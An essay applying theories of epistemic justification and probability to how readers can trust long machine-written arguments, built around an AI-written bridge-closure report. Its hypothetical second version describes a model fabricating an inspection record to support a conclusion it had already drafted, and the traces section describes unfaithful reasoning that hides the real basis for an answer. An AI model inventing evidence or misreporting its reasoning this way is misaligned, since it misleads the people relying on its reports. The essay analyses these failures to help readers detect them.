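# Foundationalist and coherentist standards for trusting long machine-generated justifications

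## The regress problem and the arguments machines write

The regress problem belongs to epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. Anyone who makes a claim should have a reason for it, but a reason helps only if it is itself supported, so the same demand applies to the reason, then to the reason behind it, and so on. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about where this regress leads and whether any belief can be justified.

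The problem now has a practical side, because AI systems write arguments too long for any person to check in full. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified a proof of the hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, one day after the proof was released, although it ran to 17 million lines of code. Most machine-written arguments are more ordinary, such as a safety report, a legal analysis, or a summary of the evidence on a drug. On a smaller scale, their readers also have to accept or reject a whole argument when they can read only part of it.

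### Agrippa's trilemma

Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017), in *The Regress Problem*, introduce the difficulty with a snake. Someone believes that there is a poisonous snake under the bed, because a neighbour has come round with news of an escape. The neighbour has the news from a police text message, the police have it from the director of the zoo, and the director has it from the curator of the reptile house. If q is the belief about the snake and each A is a reason for the item to its left, the chain looks like this:

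q ← A₁ ← A₂ ← A₃ ← A₄ …

A chain of reasons can run on without end, stop at a reason that has no further reason behind it, or return to a claim already in it. Philosophers call this Agrippa's trilemma, after a Greek sceptic. The classic text is by a later sceptic, Sextus Empiricus, who probably lived in the second or third century CE, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (*Sextus Empiricus*, 2014).

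Sextus Empiricus, in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, treats each possibility as a way to stop an opponent. An endless chain gives the argument no starting point. In a circular argument, the evidence for the disputed claim depends on the claim itself, so neither can establish the other. He spends most effort on the opponent who assumes something and builds on it. If one side may assume a claim without proof, the other side may assume the opposite with equal right. And if assuming something were enough to prove anything, the opponent could just assume the conclusion instead of arguing for it. Sextus advises suspending judgement, which means more than having no opinion, because the sceptic has examined the arguments on both sides, finds them evenly matched and goes on investigating.

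The philosopher Ali Hasan points out in *The Structure of Justification* that a chain of justification may also stop at a belief that is itself unjustified, a possibility the trilemma tends to hide. Hasan's example is a person over six feet tall who believes that aliens have abducted everyone over that height, and therefore concludes that he or she was abducted. The inference is valid, but it rests on an unjustified belief. Hasan calls this "garbage foundationalism". Hardly anyone defends it as a way for beliefs to be justified, but many fluent bad arguments have this structure.

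### Three answers

Foundationalism is the view that chains of reasons may stop at beliefs that are justified without support from other beliefs, and that every other justified belief ultimately rests on these. Aristotle held a version of it, arguing that not all knowledge comes from demonstration. Modern candidates for these basic beliefs include "I have a headache" and "two marbles are twice as many as one", because it is hard to think of any further claim on which their justification depends. Foundationalists disagree about what justifies such beliefs.

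Coherentism is the view that beliefs are justified by fitting together in a mutually supporting system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, coherentists reject the idea that justification passes along a line from one belief to the next, rather than defending circular arguments. Whole systems of belief are justified first, by how well their parts fit together, and a single belief is justified by its place in such a system. The usual analogy is to court witnesses whose agreeing testimonies can support a verdict that none of them could support alone. Critics reply that the sentences of a good realistic novel also fit together, which doesn't justify believing them.

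Infinitism, the most recent of the three to be taken seriously, is the view that a chain of reasons can justify a belief even if it never ends. Its main defender, Peter Klein, derives it from two rules, which Atkinson and Peijnenburg set out. The first forbids circles, so if A is among the reasons behind q, at whatever distance, then q may not be among the reasons behind A. The second forbids arbitrary stops, so every reason must have a further reason available. Together, the rules require a chain that neither repeats nor ends. Klein requires only that a person be able to call on these reasons, not that they have already thought through infinitely many, which a finite mind could not do. Similarly, most people can work out 366 + 71 without having held any belief about the sum beforehand.

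### Arguments as graphs

Real arguments are rarely single chains. A claim usually has several supports, and one piece of evidence may support several claims. A justification graph represents this structure as a set of claims joined by arrows, each running from a supporting claim to the claim it supports. A leaf is a claim that no other claim in the graph supports, such as a measurement, a citation or an axiom. A step is one inference from a claim's immediate supports to that claim.

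Suppose an AI system has written a report whose conclusion is that a road bridge should close. The argument has six claims.

| Label | Claim | Support given in the report |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Strain in the main girder is higher than a year ago under the same traffic (strain gauge) | None |
| R2 | The deck sags further than a year ago under the same traffic (displacement sensor) | None |
| I | The main girder has a long crack (inspection record) | None |
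| M1 | The girder is losing stiffness | R1 and R2 |
| M2 | The crack has weakened the girder | I |
| C | The bridge should close | M1 and M2 |

The two sensor readings and the inspection record are the leaves. The five arrows form only three steps, since R1 and R2 jointly support M1, and M1 and M2 jointly support C.

In a second version of the case, the report's text is identical, but the inspection record was filled in by a model rather than an inspector. The model worked from an earlier draft of the report, which already recommended closing the bridge, and entered the kind of crack that would account for that recommendation. An arrow therefore runs from C into I, so I is not a leaf, and the graph contains the loop C → I → M2 → C.

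Only two of the trilemma's three outcomes can occur within a finished text. The text contains finitely many claims, so a reader who starts at any claim and follows the arrows backwards must eventually reach a leaf, which has no stated support, or return to a claim already passed. An endless chain can begin only when a reader asks what supports the leaves, because a language model will readily produce another reason for as long as anyone keeps asking.

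R1 is a leaf because the report offers nothing in support of it, but whether anyone is justified in believing R1 depends on facts outside the report, such as when an engineer last calibrated the gauge. A foundationalist who sees that an argument ends in leaves therefore still has to ask whether those leaves are foundations.

### Traces and proofs

Machines write at least two very different kinds of justification. One is the reasoning trace, the text a language model writes before it gives its answer. Another is the formal proof, which is written in a formal language so that a program can check every step.

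A trace links its steps with ordinary phrases like "so" and "which suggests", and a reader has to judge how strong each inference is. The trace also omits many of the leaves that a full graph of the argument would show. The bridge report assumes that the sensors work, that traffic in the two years was comparable, and that a bridge with a failing girder ought to close. Without that last assumption, facts about girders don't support any conclusion about what someone should do. Competent readers fill in such assumptions without noticing, so they can easily miss a false one.

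A trace may also be unfaithful, meaning that it does not state the considerations that in fact produced the answer. If the request hinted that the council wanted the bridge shut, and the model reached its answer because of that hint but cited the sensor readings as its grounds, the trace would be unfaithful. Epistemologists draw a similar distinction for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* says that a person can have good reasons for a belief without basing the belief on them. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) describes a related gap in a language model whose explanations were well grounded in what it could observe but whose actions often failed. This is at best indirect evidence of unfaithfulness, since actions can fail for other reasons.

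How much unfaithfulness matters depends on how much of the argument the reader checks. Someone who checks every leaf and every step of the bridge argument can accept the argument on its merits, however the model reached its conclusion. But a reader who reads a tenth of it and trusts the rest because that tenth seems careful is treating the trace as evidence of how the model worked, and an unfaithful trace is poor evidence of that.

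Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice a computer does the checking, because there are too many steps to check by hand. The idea is about a century old. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, gives David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a sequence of statements A₁, …, Aₙ in which every Aᵢ either is an axiom or follows from two earlier statements, some Aⱼ and the conditional Aⱼ ⇒ Aᵢ. The last statement is the one proved.

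If such a proof is drawn as a graph, every arrow runs from a lower-numbered line to a higher-numbered one. Following the arrows backwards lowers the line number at every step, so the path can never revisit a line and must reach an axiom in fewer than n steps. This rules out circles and endless chains, and the reader can see every axiom the proof uses. But the axioms themselves are still assumed without proof, and Sextus's complaint about people who assume their starting points applies to them as much as to any other assumption.

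### Four ways an argument can fail

The simplest failure is a false leaf. For example, the strain gauge may have worked loose, so that its readings have been drifting for months. Rereading the report can't reveal this, because the fault is on the bridge. Consistency in the rest of the argument offers little protection. In one of the settings that *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* covers, a language model's chains of reasoning were internally consistent, yet only 41% of its hypotheses matched reality.

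A bad step is different because the leaves may all be true. Both sensor readings could be accurate and the girder perfectly stiff if an unusually hot week caused the strain and the sag. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a clearer example, a prediction that Fred will die soon because the lifeline on his palm is short. The line is short, but its length has no known bearing on when Fred will die. A more ordinary bad step came to light in mathematics in autumn 2026, after OpenAI released 722 machine-written papers. Kevin Buzzard reported in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that a sign error led to the retraction of three of them, none of which had come with code for the proof checker Lean.

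False leaves and bad steps correspond to the two halves of a principle the encyclopedia discusses. To be justified in believing P on the basis of E, a person must be justified in believing E, and must also be justified in believing that E makes P probable. Few philosophers dispute the first requirement, but the second is contested, and it matters a lot for long arguments. If it holds, a reader needs grounds for trusting every step, though perhaps not separate grounds for each. Some critics think a person need only grasp the connection, without having a justified belief about it, but this does not help someone who has never looked at the step. Others require only that the inference come from a process that reliably leads from truths to truths. On that view, a person might gain a justified belief from steps nobody has read, so long as whatever produced them is reliable. The principle as stated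 is the safer guide for machine-written arguments, because the reliability of the process is usually in doubt.

The second version of the bridge case contains a hidden circle. Each step can pass inspection on its own, because a long crack does weaken a girder, and a weakened girder that is also losing stiffness is a good reason to close a bridge. The dates don't reveal the circle either, since the draft came first, then the record, then the final report. A reader can find it only by tracing where the record's content came from. The conclusion could still be true, and the girder might even have a crack, but the record is no longer a reason to think so. Only the two sensors still support closing the bridge.

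Finally, even if every leaf is true, every step is good and nothing is circular, the reader can still form a false belief by misunderstanding the conclusion. The bridge report might define "close" in an appendix as closing to lorries above a certain weight, while the council reads it as closing to everyone. Formal proofs can also be misread this way. In a post quoted in part by theHigherGeometer (2026) on the social network Mathstodon, Buzzard counted 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code and found that in around 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One of those papers contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is a corollary from partway through the paper. OpenAI had never said otherwise, but a reader who saw the paper and the code together could easily have thought that a computer had checked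 the conjecture.

### The question

One response is to insist on checking everything. Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow at the Université du Québec à Montréal, comes close to this in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but regards this as "basically an appeal to authority", and holds that by a methodical sceptic's standard, you don't know a result until you have studied it and convinced yourself. For an argument that would take several lifetimes to read, that standard amounts to Sextus's advice to suspend judgement. Accepting whatever reads well is no better, since the two versions of the bridge report read exactly alike.

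The question is what a person who can't check a whole justification graph must know about it to be justified in accepting its conclusion. An engineer at the council with one free afternoon could check the inference from the readings to the loss of stiffness, drive out to test the gauge, or reread the whole report. The engineer could also phone the inspector named on the record, which would take five minutes and is the only one of these checks likely to reveal that no inspection took place.

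## Philosophical arguments: what each theory asks of an argument

Philosophers developed foundationalism, coherentism and infinitism to explain when a person's own beliefs are justified, but each theory also suggests a rule for when a reader should accept the conclusion of a justification graph. So does foundherentism, Susan Haack's view that justification needs both input from experience and mutual support among beliefs.

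| Theory | Accept the conclusion if |
|---|---|
| Foundationalism | Every line of support ends in a trusted leaf, no claim supports itself, and every step is good |
| Coherentism | The claims hang together better than their rivals, and go on doing so as new observations come in |
| Infinitism | A further reason, not yet used, is available whenever someone asks for one |
| Foundherentism | The claims fit both the observations and one another, and the reasons for each claim are secure without its help |

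### The rules applied to the bridge

In *The Raft and the Pyramid*, Ernest Sosa compares the foundationalist's structure to a pyramid. Every branch ends, and the claims directly below a claim must jointly support it. Such support is well-founded, meaning that a reader can trace it back to leaves without passing through the supported claim. The first version of the bridge report has well-founded support throughout, so a foundationalist should accept its conclusion if the two sensors and the inspector deserve trust and the three steps are good. In the second version, where a model made up the inspection record to suit an earlier draft, the only support for M2 (the crack has weakened the girder) runs through the conclusion, C. Once the reader discards M2, C rests on the loss of stiffness alone. The report contains no argument that this loss alone justifies closing a bridge, so the reader has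 a new step to judge.

Coherentists need some measure of how well claims fit together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the version Laurence BonJour defended in 1985 starts with logical consistency. A system then gains coherence from the number and strength of its inferential connections, and loses coherence if it contains unexplained anomalies or divides into largely unconnected parts. By these criteria, the bridge report is more coherent than the rival explanation that a hot week caused the strain and the sag, because that explanation leaves the crack as an unrelated coincidence.

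The report does just as well when a model has invented the crack, and may even do better. The encyclopedia suggests dividing the number of connections by the number of beliefs, so that a system doesn't gain coherence merely by being large. The first version of the report has five arrows among six claims, a ratio of 0.83. The hidden arrow from C to the inspection record completes the circle and raises the ratio to 1. Only the requirement about new observations can expose the invention, for example when an engineer next goes under the deck and finds no crack.

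An infinitist would keep asking the report's author for reasons. The author could defend the strain reading by saying that a technician calibrated the gauge in March, and defend the calibration by saying that the laboratory tests its equipment against a national standard. Truthful answers about the invented inspection record would soon lead back to the draft's recommendation, and infinitists forbid circular reasoning. But a language model may instead answer that inspectors are well trained, and then give a reason for that.

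Haack compares justification to solving a crossword. An entry has to fit both its clue and the entries that cross it, and a solver can be confident of one that does, even though the crossing entries were partly guesswork. The clues correspond to experience and the crossing entries to a person's other beliefs. Haack (1997), in *Reply to BonJour*, holds that how justified a belief is depends on how strongly the evidence favours it, how secure the person's reasons are independently of that belief, and how comprehensive the evidence is.

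The invented record fails on independent security. It is like a crossing word that the solver chose to fit a favourite answer and then counted as confirming it. Even the first version of the report is weak on comprehensiveness, because it omits temperatures, which would help distinguish a failing girder from a hot week. If an inspector really found a crack, the sensors are more likely to be working, so on the crossword model the inspection supports the readings as well as the conclusion. Strict foundationalism excludes the support for the readings, because it lets support run only from basic beliefs to derived ones. The moderate version that van Cleve defends in *Why Coherence Is not Enough* requires only that derived beliefs get at least part of their justification from basic ones.

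### Whether a leaf can be a foundation

The weak point of the foundationalist rule is the word "trusted". Foundationalists have traditionally said that experience makes the most basic beliefs trustworthy, because in experience some facts are simply given to us. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, Wilfrid Sellars says this idea is meant to explain how knowledge of the world could rest on facts known without inference. He attacked the idea, and his criticism inspired an argument now called the Sellarsian dilemma.

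BonJour (1978), in *Can Empirical Knowledge Have a Foundation?*, gives the argument its standard form. Suppose someone believes a book is red because they are directly aware of its being red. If this awareness includes the thought that the book is red, it can support the belief, but the thought might be wrong and so needs support itself. If the awareness includes no thought, it needs no justification, but it's hard to see how it could give the person a reason to believe one thing rather than another. BonJour also considers a state that is enough like a belief to justify other beliefs but not enough like one to need justification. He rejects it, arguing that the same feature, asserting that something is so, both enables a state to justify beliefs and makes it need justification.

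The strain gauge is a rough parallel. Its voltage is neither true nor false, so it can't be a premise. The log entry recording higher strain than last year can be a premise, but it would be false if someone had wired the gauge wrongly.

One group of foundationalists replies that the dilemma overlooks how several acts of awareness can together justify a belief. On their account, a person in pain can be acquainted with the pain, with the thought "I am in pain", and with the match between the two. None of these acts is a judgement, so none needs justifying, and a person who has all three could hardly need anything more to justify the belief. Acquaintance with the match matters because people can be bad at recognising even their own experiences. Someone looking at a patch of fuchsia might believe that it is fuchsia and be right only by luck.

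This may well work for pains and colours, but it does little for the bridge, since nobody is acquainted in this sense with the strain in a girder. The starting premises of machine-written arguments are mostly measurements, records and citations, so a theory that trusts only what is immediately before the mind would leave readers with almost no premises they could rely on.

BonJour has a more general argument, which applies to leaves of any kind. Whatever feature is supposed to make a belief basic, that feature has to be a reason for thinking the belief true. If φ stands for the feature and B for the belief, there must be an argument of this form:

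1. B has feature φ.
2. Beliefs with feature φ are highly likely to be true.
3. Therefore B is highly likely to be true.

For the strain reading, φ might be the feature of coming from a recently calibrated gauge. BonJour holds that at least one of the premises must rest on experience, because pure thought can't establish a particular fact about the world. He also holds that the person must grasp the argument, since otherwise it gives them no reason to believe anything. B then depends on another belief drawn from experience, such as one about the calibration, so it isn't basic.

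Reliabilists deny that the person has to grasp any such argument. In Alvin Goldman's early version of the theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, meaning one whose results are usually true, and the person has no good reason to doubt it. Some processes, such as perception, don't start from beliefs, and their results are the foundations. Inference does start from beliefs, so Goldman requires only that its results are usually true when those beliefs are true. An inferred belief is then justified if the beliefs it came from were justified. This closely fits a justification graph, where reliable sources justify the leaves and reliable steps justify everything else. The council could be justified in believing the strain reading without knowing anything about the gauge, as long as the gauge is in fact reliable.

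BonJour thought this was like stopping a regress of causes by declaring that certain events don't need a cause. His best-known counterexample is Norman, a reliable clairvoyant who doesn't know he is one. Norman finds himself believing that the President is in New York. The belief is true and a reliable process produced it, but from Norman's point of view it's a hunch, and most people judge it unjustified.

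Jack Lyons describes a case that is closer to machine-written proofs. Scientists implant a device in someone who is asleep. The device responds to the person's ordinary perceptual beliefs by picking a complex theorem of logic at random and making the person believe it. Every belief it produces is true, so the process is extremely reliable, yet the person doesn't seem justified in believing the theorems. A reliabilist can answer that the process isn't inference, but then has to explain what makes something an inference without requiring the person to see the connection between premises and conclusion.

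BonJour's demand counts against coherentism just as much, because coherence is also a feature φ that is supposed to make beliefs likely to be true. Sosa points out that a coherentist who accepts the demand must be justified in believing both that coherent beliefs are mostly true and that the belief in question coheres with the rest. Those beliefs need justifying in turn, and Sosa calls the result "a quicksand of endless depth". If the demand rules out every theory, it's probably too strong as a condition on all justified belief.

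This is still a reasonable demand to make of a machine-written report. Someone deciding whether to accept the strain reading needs evidence that the gauge is reliable, such as its calibration record. Knowing that the reading is justified if the gauge is reliable isn't enough. So for a reader, a trusted leaf is one whose source they have grounds to think reliable. Those grounds will rest on further grounds, and the reader will stop at some point without reaching anything BonJour would call a foundation.

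### Whether fitting together is enough

Coherentists instead compare a person's beliefs to a raft at sea, an image Sosa takes from the philosopher Otto Neurath. The crew can replace any plank, but only while standing on the others, and the raft never docks for repairs.

Two objections to coherentism start from the fact that coherence is a relation among beliefs. The isolation objection is that a system of beliefs could be perfectly coherent and have nothing to do with the world. The alternative-systems objection is that for any coherent system, there could be others that are just as coherent and contradict it. If coherence were all that mattered, a person would be equally justified in holding any of them.

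Sosa describes someone with a splitting headache who believes that they have a headache. Suppose that belief were replaced with its opposite, along with the few others that depend on it, such as "I am in pain" and "someone is in pain". The new set of beliefs would be about as coherent as the old one, and the headache would be just as bad. Yet only the original belief is justified, and the difference is due to the headache, which is neither a belief nor a relation among beliefs. The same argument applies to someone who looks at an oblong table and believes that it's square, provided that they also adjust their beliefs about which other objects in the room have the same shape.

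Beliefs like these are easy to swap because they are close to experience and only loosely tied to the rest of the system. The same is true of the leaves of a report. Suppose the report said instead that the readings match last year's, the inspector found no crack, the girder is sound, and the bridge can stay open. It would be as coherent as the original, and a language model could write either in a few seconds.

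BonJour tried to answer these objections from within coherentism. He used the term "cognitively spontaneous" for beliefs that occur to people without inference, as when someone glances up and believes that it's raining. His observation requirement was that a justified system must contain beliefs of this kind, along with the belief that they are likely to be true, based partly on their past record. The acceptance rule's clause about new observations derives from this requirement.

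Haack found that this requirement can be read in two ways. If the system need only contain the belief that some of its beliefs come from observation, the requirement is coherentist, but a fantasy could meet it. If some of the beliefs must really come from observation, the requirement secures contact with the world, but justification no longer depends only on relations among beliefs. BonJour (1997), in *Haack on Justification and Experience*, accepts the criticism. He had earlier argued that an invented system would soon break down if someone actually lived by it, but he now saw that this argument relies on a person's awareness of which beliefs really occur to them, which a strict coherentist is not entitled to assume. He gave up pure coherentism and later became a foundationalist.

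The same point applies to machine-written text. A section describing how a report was updated after new inspections makes the report more coherent, but it is only more text. New observations support an argument when they come from outside it and could have counted against it. Many philosophers who no longer treat coherence as the whole of justification still think it can strengthen beliefs that already have some support of their own, though results in probability theory limit by how much.

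### Reasons on request

Peter Klein requires only that further reasons be available, which deals fairly well with the limits of a finite mind. A more serious objection for machine-written arguments is that an endless chain can be built for any claim P, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology* shows. The first reason is "Q, and if Q then P". The next is "R, and if R then the first reason", and so on. Replacing P with "not P" gives an endless chain for the opposite conclusion. Klein replies that a proper account of availability will rule out having both chains except in paradoxical cases.

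Sosa's less artificial example uses perfect numbers, which are whole numbers equal to the sum of their factors other than themselves, such as 6 (1 + 2 + 3). Someone believes there is at least one perfect number above 100 because there are at least two, believes there are at least two because there are at least three, and so on without end. Each belief follows from the next, but if the person knows nothing else about perfect numbers, none of the beliefs is justified. The same series of beliefs about even numbers would be justified for anyone who knows a proof that there are infinitely many even numbers. Both series have the same structure, so structure alone can't justify the second.

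Hasan concludes that adding more beliefs, even infinitely many, doesn't make any of them more likely to be true. Klein holds that justification emerges from a chain of reasons as a whole rather than passing along it from a starting point, but Hasan replies that this still doesn't link the beliefs to the truth.

Because a language model can easily generate further reasons, their availability is weak evidence for its conclusion. Questioning an argument's author is still worthwhile when the answers can be checked. For example, "A technician calibrated the gauge in March" is a useful reply because the council can look up the calibration.

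### What the crossword adds, and what it leaves open

Foundherentism holds up well in these disputes. It gives experience the role that coherentism couldn't give it, and it allows mutual support as long as the reasons are independently secure. In 1997 BonJour called Haack's approach extremely promising, but he thought it left the Sellarsian dilemma unsolved. Haack would describe a person's evidence by saying, for example, that their visual state is the kind a nearby, well-lit rabbit normally produces. BonJour asks how a wordless experience lets the person use that description as a reason. Haack answers that the description only has to be true of the person, who doesn't have to believe it. That answer may not satisfy anyone who finds the dilemma compelling.

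Her theory also matters for reasoning traces because she first identifies the experiences and beliefs that actually sustain a person's belief, and only then asks how well their contents support it. If two people believe the same thing, the one who believes it because of stronger evidence is better justified. An unfaithful trace would mislead anyone who judged a model this way.

### A source that vouches for itself

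The problem of easy knowledge, which Stewart Cohen raised in 2002, affects any theory that lets a source justify beliefs before anyone has evidence that the source is reliable. Suppose a table looks red to a shopper, who concludes that it is red. From this, the shopper infers that it isn't a white table under red lights, having only looked at it. That seems too easy, because a white table under red lights would have looked the same.

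In another form of the problem, often called bootstrapping, a source's own outputs appear to show that it is reliable. An engineer reads the strain gauge, believes the value it shows, and records the reading as correct, with no evidence except the gauge itself. After a hundred readings, the gauge has a perfect record. A broken gauge would have the same record, because this method could never count a reading as wrong.

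Philosophers disagree about where the mistake lies. A few, including Fred Dretske and Robert Nozick, reject the shopper's inference because they deny that people are always justified in believing the obvious consequences of their justified beliefs. Others, such as James Pryor and Michael Bergmann, accept that these arguments are useless against someone who doubts the source, but say they can still justify the beliefs of someone who has no such doubts. Cohen finds this implausible because the arguments don't seem to justify anyone's beliefs. Traditional foundationalists attribute the problem to trusting sources too readily, but someone could use acquaintance to support the reliability of acquaintance in the same way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* concludes that no solution is completely satisfactory.

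The disagreement matters less than it might seem when a system vouches for its own work. Even the most generous reply helps only people who have no reason to doubt the source, and readers of machine-written arguments do have reason, because such arguments are known to contain false starting premises and bad steps. If the model that wrote the bridge report rereads it and judges it sound, that gives a doubtful reader very little further reason to trust it.

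A self-check can still reveal errors, as when a model rereads its report and notices that two figures don't add up. The value of a clean result depends on whether the check would have caught a mistake. Recomputing a sum by another method might well catch one, but asking the model whether the inspection took place probably wouldn't if its only source is the record it wrote. Similar questions arise when people use a proof checker to verify its own code.

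### When a machine holds the reasons

In all of these theories, the person who holds a belief also has the experiences and reasons that support it. The council's engineer has only a report, and the reasons in it came from a machine. BonJour touched on a similar situation when he criticised reliabilism. He observed that someone like Norman could serve other people as a "cognitive thermometer". An observer who knew that Norman's beliefs on some subject were regularly true would have a good reason to adopt them, even though Norman had no good reason to hold them.

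A reader of machine-written text is in the position of BonJour's observer. The reader doesn't have to decide whether a language model has beliefs, or whether those beliefs are justified, but does need evidence that the model's output on this kind of question is usually right. BonJour stipulates that his observer knows the source is reliable, whereas the engineer has to find evidence of reliability.

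The engineer's justification graph therefore differs from the report's. Its leaf is the engineer's observation that the report contains certain sentences. A single step leads from that observation to each claim, and every step relies on the belief that reports like this are accurate. The strain reading is a leaf in the report's graph but a conclusion in the engineer's. If the engineer tests the gauge, the reading gains some support that doesn't come from the report. The untested claims still depend on the belief that the report is accurate, and if that belief is false, they may all be wrong, however independent they look in the report.

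Coherentism also leads to a different verdict when applied to the engineer's beliefs. All of those beliefs must cohere, including what the engineer knows about how language models produce reports. A tightly consistent report might fit badly with these beliefs if the engineer has seen models invent records. An infinitist would ask whether the further reasons are available to the engineer, and reasons that come only from questioning the same model further give the engineer more to take on trust. People depend on human experts in much the same way, but they can usually find out something about an expert's training and past record, and they can often ask a second expert who learned the facts independently.

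## Probability theory: how doubt builds up along a chain

Suppose the council's engineer finds good evidence that 99 in 100 steps in reports like this one are right. That doesn't settle how far to trust the conclusion of a long argument, because people often confuse two probabilities that the evidence bears on. One is the chance that the whole argument is sound, meaning that every leaf is true and every step is valid, and the other is the chance that the conclusion is true. A sound argument always has a true conclusion, but an unsound one can too. For example, the bridge might need closing even if the strain gauge was loose.

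### The chance that the whole argument is sound

If errors are independent, a mistake in one step makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely. The chance that every step is right is then the product of the separate chances. For n steps that each have probability r of being right:

P(all n steps right) = rⁿ

In *Reliability of mathematical inference*, Avigad (2020) uses an error rate of 1% per step to show how quickly reliability falls as an argument gets longer. The chance that every step is right is about 37% for 100 steps, under 14% for 200 and under 2% for 400. For a 100-step argument to have a 95% chance of being free of error, each step would have to be right about 99.95% of the time.

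Multiplying the steps' probabilities assumes that errors are independent, which is a strong assumption. A model that misreads a unit in one line may well misread it in the next ten, and when errors cluster like this, the product underestimates the chance that the argument is sound. Suppose each step is right 99% of the time. If the steps in a 100-step argument are always either all right or all wrong, the argument is sound 99% of the time. If every such argument instead contains exactly one bad step, equally likely to be any of the 100, each step is still right 99% of the time but no argument is sound. Accuracy of 99% per step is therefore compatible with any chance of soundness from 0 to 99%.

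The philosopher Ernest Adams worked out a limit that doesn't depend on independence. He defined the uncertainty of a claim, u, as 1 minus its probability. If premises A₁, …, Aₙ validly imply a conclusion C, then:

u(C) ≤ u(A₁) + … + u(Aₙ)

The conclusion of a valid argument can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the chance of that is at most the sum of the premises' chances of being false. A valid argument from 1,000 premises, each with an uncertainty of 0.0001, therefore has a conclusion with an uncertainty of at most 0.1. If the premises were independent, the chance that at least one was false would be about 0.095, close to this bound. A reader who doubts a step can add it as a premise, such as "if both readings are right, the girder is losing stiffness".

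Adams's bound is useless once the uncertainties add up to 1 or more, since no uncertainty can exceed 1. A hundred premises with an uncertainty of 0.01 each reach that total. For the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, keeping the total down to 0.01 would require an average uncertainty of less than one in a billion per line, and no human reader is that reliable. When a single program checks every line, the main doubt is about the program, and there is no need to add up a separate doubt for each line.

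### The preface paradox

In 1965 the logician David Makinson described an author who has checked every statement in a book and believes each of them, but apologises in the preface for the errors that must remain. Both attitudes seem reasonable, yet the author's beliefs can't all be true.

Suppose the book contains 5,000 statements, each with an independent 99.9% chance of being true. On average, five of them will be false, and the chance that none is false is under 1%. The author can therefore be very confident of any particular statement while being almost certain that the book contains a mistake.

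This is a paradox for anyone who holds that a person justified in believing each of two claims is also justified in believing both together. The author could apply that principle repeatedly and become justified in believing that the book has no errors. Some philosophers reject the principle, while others keep it and deny that high probability is enough to justify belief. The author's position is consistent if it is stated only in probabilities, because each statement can have a probability of 0.999 while the probability that all of them are true is 0.007.

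A reader checking a long argument is in the same position. If they miss, on average, one bad step per thousand steps read, they should still expect errors after reading 5,000 steps and finding nothing wrong. How much damage an error does depends on the shape of the justification graph. In a single chain, every claim after a bad step loses its support, whereas a false entry in an encyclopaedia does not affect the other entries.

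### The chance that the conclusion is true

A claim that has lost its support may still be true. Let p be a claim that supports q, let a be the probability of q if p is true, and let b be the probability of q if p is false. Since p must be one or the other:

P(q) = a·P(p) + b·(1 − P(p)) = b + (a − b)·P(p)

Multiplying along the chain keeps only a·P(p) and omits the cases where q is true but p is false. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017), in *Fading Foundations*, trace this omission through a long dispute. In 1929 the philosopher C. I. Lewis argued that probable beliefs must ultimately rest on something certain, because otherwise an endless chain of probable reasons would reduce the conclusion's probability to zero. Bertrand Russell made the same mistake in 1948, and admitted it when Hans Reichenbach pointed it out in a letter. Lewis doubted that the missing term would make any difference.

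It makes a large difference. Suppose a and b are the same at every step. There is one probability, L, that a step leaves unchanged, and solving L = b + (a − b)L gives L = b / (1 − a + b). Each step then multiplies the distance from L by (a − b). After n steps from a starting claim s:

P(q) = L + (a − b)ⁿ · (P(s) − L)

Atkinson and Peijnenburg illustrate this with a bacterium called Barbara. A bacterium has a certain trait with probability 0.99 if its mother has it and 0.04 if its mother lacks it. L is therefore 0.04/0.05, or 0.8, and each generation reduces the probability's distance from 0.8 by 5%. They calculate Barbara's chance of having the trait from two different starting points.

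| Generations between the first bacterium and Barbara | First bacterium has the trait with probability 0.70 | First bacterium has the trait with probability 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.710 | 0.935 |
| 10 | 0.743 | 0.885 |
| 25 | 0.774 | 0.840 |
| 100 | 0.799 | 0.801 |
| No limit | 0.8 | 0.8 |

After 100 steps, the starting claim has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. Changing it from certainly false to certainly true would change the result by less than one percentage point. Atkinson and Peijnenburg call this "fading foundations".

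Suppose the first bacterium in the same family certainly has the trait, and whether each later one has it depends only on whether its mother does. The chance that all of the next 100 generations have the trait is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.37, but the chance that the hundredth has it is 0.80.

The engineer shouldn't find that 0.80 reassuring. If a conclusion has the same probability whether its distant evidence is true or false, that evidence gives it almost no support. In a chain like this, checking the last few steps would be more useful than testing a gauge 100 steps away from the conclusion. The final value also depends heavily on b. If b were 0.001 instead of 0.04, the probability would eventually settle at 0.09.

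Foundations don't always fade. If a is 1 and b is 0, each claim is true exactly when the one before it is, and the start keeps its full weight over any distance. It also keeps some weight if a approaches 1 and b approaches 0 quickly enough as the chain goes further back. In one of the book's examples, its weight levels off at a half. A leaf at the far end of a tightly linked argument can therefore matter as much as one close to the conclusion, so the engineer needs to know roughly how tight the links are before deciding which leaves to test.

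### What fading does for infinitism

This result gives infinitists an answer to Lewis, because an endless chain of probable reasons usually gives its conclusion a definite probability above zero, even without a starting claim. It also helps make sense of Peter Klein's view that justification emerges from a chain as a whole. As a chain gets longer, more of the conclusion's probability comes from the links taken together and less from the start.

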